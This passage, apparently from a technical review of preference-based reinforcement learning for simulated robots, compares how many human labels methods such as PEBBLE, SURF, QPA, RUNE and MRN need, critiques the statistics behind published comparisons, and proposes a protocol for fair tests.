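Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per query. The human trials of few-shot learning took 9 to 11 seconds, including time spent waiting for four policies to train. These rates give the following totals:

| Labels | Example | At 3–5 seconds | At 9–11 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Walker walking, in the SURF, SDP and QPA papers | 5–8 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
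| 400 | Window Open, SURF | 20–33 minutes | 60–73 minutes |
| 1,000 | Quadruped walking, SURF | 50–83 minutes | 2.5–3.1 hours |
| 2,500 | Window Open, PEBBLE | 2.1–3.5 hours | 6.3–7.6 hours |
| 7,500 | Hammer, SDP | 6.3–10.4 hours | 19–23 hours |
| 50,000 | PEBBLE's largest budget | 42–69 hours | 125–153 hours |

Park and colleagues write that a budget of 100 or 1,000 queries takes "only few human minutes". That is about right for 100 queries, but watching 1,000 pairs of 60-step clips at 25 steps per second takes 40 minutes, even if both clips play at once and the person decides instantly.

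New teachers are slower still. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, each volunteer gave 40 or 48 labels to each of two agents in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. That works out at 38 to 68 seconds per label, including the consent form, instructions, a practice round, waiting and a questionnaire. With so few labels, most of the session is spent on things other than answering, so halving the number of labels would shorten the session by much less than half.

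Papers also count skipped queries differently. Hejna and Sadigh count a skip towards the budget, while Hu and colleagues don't. If a person skips one query in five, a budget of 100 labels allows 100 queries and 80 answers under the first rule, but 125 queries and 100 answers under the second.

### QPA, SURF and PEBBLE at equal budgets

Hu and colleagues ran all three methods with the same number of labels and the same feedback schedule. The table gives average returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the last three, with standard deviations:

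| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | |
| | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | |
| Walker running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah running | 60 | 301 ± 144 | 379 ± 256 | 529 ± 59 | 812 |
| | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | |
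| | 140 | 499 ± 204 | 591 ± 62 | 648 ± 65 | |
| Quadruped walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped running | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 342 ± 103 | 404 ± 100 | 660 |
| | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 |
| | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
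| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA has the highest average in every row. With five runs per method, though, a Welch t-test on these figures finds no significant difference between QPA and SURF in any row. It finds significant differences between QPA and PEBBLE in five rows: Walker walking at all three budgets, Cheetah running with 60 labels, and Quadruped running with 600. If QPA and SURF were equally good and the rows were independent, QPA would win all 15 comparisons about once in 33,000 tries. The rows aren't fully independent, since several share a task, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

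The averages can also mislead on the manipulation tasks. PEBBLE's average success rate on Door Open, about 80%, is what four runs at 99.5% and one at zero would give. If so, the agent usually learns the task completely and occasionally doesn't learn it at all.

Four of the tasks have several budgets, and three of them allow a useful estimate of label ratios. Interpolating between the rows gives the number of labels the other methods need to match QPA at its smallest budget:

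| Task | QPA | SURF | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking, return 672 | 60 | about 114 | more than 150 |
| Cheetah running, return 529 | 60 | about 121 | more than 140 |
| Quadruped running, return 404 | 600 | about 880 | about 990 |

QPA therefore needs a third to a half fewer labels than SURF. These estimates are rough. On Cheetah, PEBBLE reached 521 with 100 labels, so slightly luckier runs would have cut the ratio of its label count to QPA's from more than 2.3 to about 1.7.

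The ratio also depends on the chosen level of performance. With 5,000 labels on the Humanoid, all three methods score below 80, so a ratio at that level would compare methods that have all failed. With 150 labels on Walker walking, SURF and QPA are both approaching SAC's performance, so there is little difference left to measure.

### RUNE and MRN

Two other methods appear in many of these comparisons. RUNE adds its exploration bonus for disagreement to the average prediction of the reward networks:

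$$r(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the networks, and the weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training. If three networks predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.24. With the starting weight of 0.05 that Muslimani and Taylor used, the agent receives 0.512. The bonus is small, but it can tip the balance between two actions with similar predicted rewards. This also makes clips of disputed states available for later queries. If the networks all make the same mistake, there is no disagreement and no bonus.

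MRN, short for Meta-Reward-Net, changes how the reward network learns. In PEBBLE, the reward network only has to predict the teacher's preferences. MRN also checks whether a critic trained on those rewards would agree with the teacher. It does this in two nested steps, much like MAML:

$$\theta'(\psi) = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{critic}}(\theta, \psi), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi L_{\text{pref}}\big(\theta'(\psi)\big)$$

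Here $\theta$ are the critic's weights and $\psi$ are the reward network's. The inner step trains the critic on the current rewards. The outer step computes the preference loss from the critic's values, then adjusts the rewards so that the next critic update will fit the teacher's answers better. The loss uses the critic's values because the policy follows the critic and never uses the reward network directly. In Muslimani and Taylor's experiments, the outer step ran only once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

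### Rankings that change between papers

Authors know their own method best and tune it most carefully, so results for the baselines in someone else's paper are useful. Muslimani and Taylor had no stake in the order of the four algorithms to which they added SDP. Without SDP, these scored as follows (returns for the first four tasks, success rates for the rest):

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
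|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 48 | 226 | 83 | **263** | 151 |
| Walker walking | 100 | 174 | 202 | 161 | **215** |
| Cheetah running | 200 | 583 | 643 | 682 | **728** |
| Quadruped walking | 500 | 350 | **551** | 364 | 200 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | **10%** | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 20% | 26% | **48%** |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | **70%** | 62% | 66% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | **20%** | 0% | **20%** |
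| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 14% | 12% | **46%** |

Each of the four methods ranks first in at least one comparison. MRN has the best average rank, 1.9 out of 4, and the other three average between 2.6 and 2.8. If all four were equally good, ranks at least this uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

The paper's intervals understate the uncertainty. SURF's success rate on Drawer-open is 20%, with a 95% interval of ±35 points. These figures are only possible if one run always succeeded and the other four never did. The usual formula for five runs gives ±56 points.

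On the Walker, adding SDP made far more difference than changing the algorithm. Without SDP, the four algorithms' scores differed by at most 54 points, and adding it raised each score by 234 to 457 points. On the Quadruped, it raised MRN's score from 200, the lowest of the four, to 734, close to the others.

The same algorithm can also score very differently in two papers. With 100 labels on Walker walking, SURF scored 202 in Muslimani and Taylor's experiments and 611 in Hu and colleagues'. That gap of 409 is larger than the difference between SURF and PEBBLE in either paper. Muslimani and Taylor chose Control Suite queries at random, asked 20 at a time and gave the baselines 50,000 random steps, which may have used up some of the baselines' queries. Hu and colleagues chose SURF's queries by disagreement and asked 10 at a time. Neither paper tests which of these choices mattered.

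Ni and colleagues compared PEBBLE, RUNE, MRN and QPA with SENIOR in 2025, and their results contradict both earlier rankings. QPA and PEBBLE each had an average success rate of 53%. On Door Unlock, QPA succeeded 28% of the time and PEBBLE 52%, whereas Hu and colleagues found QPA slightly ahead on that task. On Door Lock, PEBBLE (82%) beat MRN (60%) and RUNE (54%), although it came last of the three in the SDP experiments. On Window Open, RUNE beat PEBBLE by 60% to 20%, but in the SDP experiments it lost by 12% to 34%. The budgets and other settings differ, and with only five runs per method, chance could explain much of the disagreement.

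RUNE and MRN together may work better than either alone. In the same experiments, RUNE averaged 60% and MRN 54%, while a combination of the two reached 70%.

MRN's results on the Quadruped are just as inconsistent. Metcalf and colleagues found that it averaged 83% of SAC's return over training with 50 labels, yet it ranked last with 500 labels in the SDP experiments.

The teacher can also change the size of a lead. With 100 perfect labels on Walker walking, QPA beat PEBBLE by 414 points in its own paper. When Driss and colleagues used a teacher that guesses between similar clips, the lead was about 50.

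Tuning is another source of bias. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for SENIOR's exploration bonus and report the best. If runs vary by 40 percentage points, as in QPA's manipulation results, the best of three equally good settings with five runs each will look about 15 points better than it is. SENIOR's average lead over plain PEBBLE and MRN is more than twice that, so picking the best rate can't explain all of it. Muslimani and Taylor also used final performance to choose between two output functions for the reward network, but they gave every method the same choice.

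### A protocol for a fair test

1. **Fix the target first.** Choose a level of performance before running anything, such as 80% of SAC's return with the true reward. Pick one that both methods can reach.
2. **Find each method's minimum.** Run every method with 50, 100, 200, 400 labels and so on until it reaches the target. The ratio of these minimums is the saving.
3. **Match the rest.** Use the same clip length, feedback schedule, number of training steps and task version. Count exploration and random data as training steps, and give each method the same number of tuning trials, on tasks that won't appear in the test.
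4. **Count all the data.** Report skipped queries, demonstrations and labels from earlier tasks. Give the cost of the next task and the total cost separately.
5. **Run enough seeds.** With a standard deviation of 150, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 300 points. Detecting 150 takes 17 runs. For success rates that vary by 40 percentage points, detecting a difference of 20 takes 64. Plot every run, since an average can hide one that failed completely.
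6. **Vary the teacher.** Repeat the test with a scripted teacher that makes mistakes and one that can't separate similar clips.
7. **Finish with people.** Recruit teachers who didn't design the method, and record their time as well as their labels. Then ask other people to judge the trained agents without knowing which method produced them.

The last step matters because a hidden reward can be a poor measure of behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' Cheetah trial, the scripted teacher ranked a robot lying back and sliding slightly forward above one standing still. Agents trained on the scripted teacher's answers sometimes rolled over, while agents trained by people ran more naturally.

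Researchers most often leave out testing their method on people other than themselves. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had done this. Of the studies with human participants, only 41% included non-experts.

The full protocol takes 136 training runs per task for each scripted teacher, with 17 runs of each of the two methods at each of the four budgets. A study with less compute could keep the first four steps and test fewer tasks, which would be more informative than five runs on each of nine tasks.

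### Choosing a method

For a new locomotion task with no earlier data, PEBBLE with QPA's queries is a sensible place to start. The change takes about 20 lines of code, needs only one reward network, and suits movements that improve gradually. On manipulation tasks, the evidence for QPA is mixed and SENIOR has stronger results, at least when the robot has to move its gripper a lot.

SDP is worth adding whenever random behaviour is clearly bad and the lowest reward is known. It helped in most of its tests and did not significantly hurt in any. It is a poor choice if doing nothing is close to the goal, because it would start by giving good behaviour a low reward.

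Few-shot learning makes sense for a group that trains the same robot on many related tasks and already has reward functions or good policies for some of them. For a single project, labelling the earlier tasks by hand would take more work than it saves.

SURF's cropping is easy to add when a clip is about equally good throughout. Its pseudo-labels are riskier, particularly when the teacher makes mistakes, and RIME's filter suits such a teacher better. If the teacher is accurate on clear differences but can't tell similar clips apart, PB² addresses the problem more directly, but it requires training three policies.

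RUNE and MRN are harder to judge. MRN did best overall in the SDP comparison but finished last on the Quadruped, and RUNE's results vary just as much. Either is worth testing with a scripted teacher on a similar task before anyone uses human labels on it.
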